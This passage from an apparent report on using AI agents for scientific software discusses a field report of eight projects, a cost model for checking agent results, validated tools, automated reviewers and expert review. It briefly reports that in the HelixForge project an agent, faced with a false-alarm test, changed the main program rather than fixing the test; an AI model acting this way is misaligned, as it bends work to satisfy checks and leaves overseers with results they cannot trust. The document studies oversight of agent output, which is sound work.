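These ratings measure only indirectly whether the analysis was right, because a reviewer can reject a correct analysis if the finding is dull or accept a wrong one if the paper reads well. Still, 11.4% is far below the success rates in the previous table, as one would expect when the agent also has to choose the question and argue for the answer.

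### OpenAI's field report on scientific software

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues) describes eight projects in which researchers used agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite scientific software, mostly for biology. OpenAI published the report in July 2026, and both corresponding authors work there. Five projects used only Codex, and three combined it with Claude Code, according to OpenAI's 2026 summary of the report, which has the same title.

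The people who ran each project wrote the account of it. Li and colleagues collected the cases afterwards and didn't reproduce every result, and the contributors mostly estimated the time saved rather than measuring it. The report therefore has no figures for interventions per task or reviewer hours.

In seven of the eight projects, people spent most of their effort on checking. They chose the test data, decided what would count as correct, and investigated differences between the old and new programs. The agents were unreliable at judging when the work was finished.

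The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing data. After the first prompt, the agent worked with essentially no human help. It built its own tests and made small changes that cut the running time by 31% while keeping the output byte-for-byte identical. This is the easiest kind of work to leave unattended, because the old program supplies an exact reference answer for any input. Most new data analyses have no such reference. Even here, the two versions could differ on inputs that the four test workloads didn't cover.

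Several of the other projects had silent errors. In bayesm, a package of statistical models, the agent's rewrite of existing methods matched the original. Its new methods gave plausible results but were defective, which the researchers discovered only after more diagnostic tests, including some on simulated data.

A faulty test can also do damage. In HelixForge, which inserts known mutations into sequencing data, a test gave a false alarm, and the agent changed the main program instead of fixing the test. Somebody therefore has to review the tests as well, especially if an agent wrote them.

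We can't tell from eight selected projects how often agents work well alone, and rewriting software differs from analyzing new data. The finding that checking is the bottleneck is more credible than the reported speed gains, because OpenAI sells the agents and has little reason to exaggerate how much work they leave for people.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a result looks fine and the user has to decide whether to have it checked. Let q be the chance that the result is silently wrong, L the loss from using it if it is, and K the cost of a check that would catch the error. Leaving the result unchecked pays only if

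q × L < K

The break-even chance of a silent failure is K / L. If a check catches only a share d of the errors, the condition becomes q × d × L < K.

Because users throw away crashes and obvious failures, q can be lower than the failure rate. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra failed 67 of its 210 runs, but the leaderboard doesn't separate silent failures from the rest. If all 67 looked plausible, q would be 32%. If only a tenth of them did, q would be about 4.5%.

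The table below applies the 32% to two analyses. The losses are invented. A specialist's time costs $100 an hour, within the $75 to $150 range that Li and colleagues use for labor.

| | Exploratory plot | Clinical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the error goes unnoticed | A researcher wastes two hours on a false lead | A trial uses the wrong dose and has to start again |
| Loss, L | $200 | $100,000 |
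| Cost of a check, K | $100 (one hour) | $1,600 (two days) |
| Expected loss without a check, at q = 32% | $64 | $32,000 |
| Decision | Leave it unchecked | Check it |
| Break-even q | 50% | 1.6% |

The same success rate leads to opposite decisions for the two analyses. If q were 4.5%, the expected losses would be $9 and $4,500, and neither decision would change. A better model matters most for analyses between these extremes, where q is close to the break-even point.

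Real checks miss some errors. If the two-day check catches 80% of errors, it saves $25,600 and leaves an expected loss of $6,400. A second, equally effective and independent check would save another $5,120, which is still more than its $1,600 cost. A third would save only $1,024, which is less than it costs. The second and third checks would save less than these amounts if they tended to miss the same errors as the first.

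If q fell to 1%, the expected loss for the clinical estimate would be $1,000, and the two-day check would cost more than it saved. A one-hour check would still save more than it cost if it caught more than a tenth of the errors. So as models improve, it often makes sense to switch to a lighter check rather than stop checking.

But an evaluator first has to establish that q is that low. By the rule of thumb for zero failures, they need about 190 checked results with no silent failures to be reasonably sure that q is below 1.6%. At $1,600 each, those checks would cost about $300,000. That could make sense for a laboratory that runs the same analysis thousands of times, but not for one that runs it twice. The result also applies only to the system tested, and Anthropic replaced Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 after two months.

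Expected loss is a poor guide when the loss falls on patients who had no say in the decision, and a hospital may have to check the estimate regardless of the expected loss. The loss can also change after the analysis is finished. A plot that nobody checked because it was exploratory may end up in a paper, so the time to check it is when somebody decides to use it for something else.

### Validated tools

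One way to lower q is to let the model choose only among tools that specialists have tested. The best direct evidence is the Earth system experiment, in which far more runs were correct when the model used validated tools than when it wrote code freely, although the reference answers may have favored the tools.

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) offers weaker support. Bioinfoysis is a harness for biological analysis that gives models written procedures for common analyses and checks that the files they report exist. Its developers found large gains in four models' average accuracy on a set of questions about DNA and protein sequences, but the report gives inconsistent figures, with a rise from 28% to 64% in the abstract and from 42% to 70% in the introduction. The harness also adds planning, memory and several cooperating agents, and the models still write their own code, so the gains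 can't be credited to the procedures alone.

Telling a model which tools to use is much less effective than restricting it to those tools. *BixBench3* named the tools and settings in its instructions, and the best model still got fewer than half of the files right.

Restricting AI to tools that people have already built and tested suits routine work, such as producing the same water-balance report every month, where each tool can be reused many times. It is less useful for new research, because somebody has to know which analysis is needed before they can build a tool for it.

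### Stronger models and automated reviewers

The main argument for relying on better models is that they are improving quickly. A user who decided in August that agents fail most scientific tasks would have had to reconsider in September. Automated review has also improved quickly, as the CRED tests showed.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its automated reviewer agrees with human decisions on conference papers about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. It also finds that newer models write better papers, but the automated reviewer scored those papers, so this finding depends on the reviewer's agreement with humans. Agreement on which papers to accept is also weak evidence that a reviewer finds errors in code.

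Automated reviewers are fast enough. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, an AI conference, where a system produced all its reviews in less than 24 hours. It caught more planted errors than the same kind of model working without the system's stages and tools. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. These preferences don't prove that the AI reviews were more accurate, but the respondents knew the field.

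*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a more demanding test, because 45 scientists judged the individual points in reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. GPT-5.2 did better than the best human reviewer of each paper on correctness, importance and evidence combined, but it also made more incorrect points. The overlap between two AI reviewers was 21.0%, compared with 3.1% between two people, so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person. In the clinical example, two AI reviews would therefore save less than the formula for independent checks gives.

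### An expert's approval

The OpenAI field report supports keeping an expert in charge, since people's checks exposed silent errors in several projects. Autonomous Science Bench supports this indirectly, because every run finished but most failed the hidden grading. Users therefore need a check other than whether the code ran, and ordinary research has no hidden grader to provide one.

An expert's approval is only as reliable as the checking behind it. In the study of Nature-family papers, a second human reviewer raised only 25.8% of the points the first had raised. Some of those points were surely matters of taste, but one expert will still miss much of what another would notice. An expert who has to approve fifty results a day will also have little time to read the averaging step or ask when a hospital recorded the data in a column.

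The three approaches work better together than alone. A laboratory can use validated tools for the steps that every analysis shares, have an automated reviewer run tests on the rest, and save the expert's time for results with a large L. It should also send the expert a random sample of the results that passed the automated review. Without that sample, the laboratory would not know how often the reviewer misses an error and would have no value of q for the decision.
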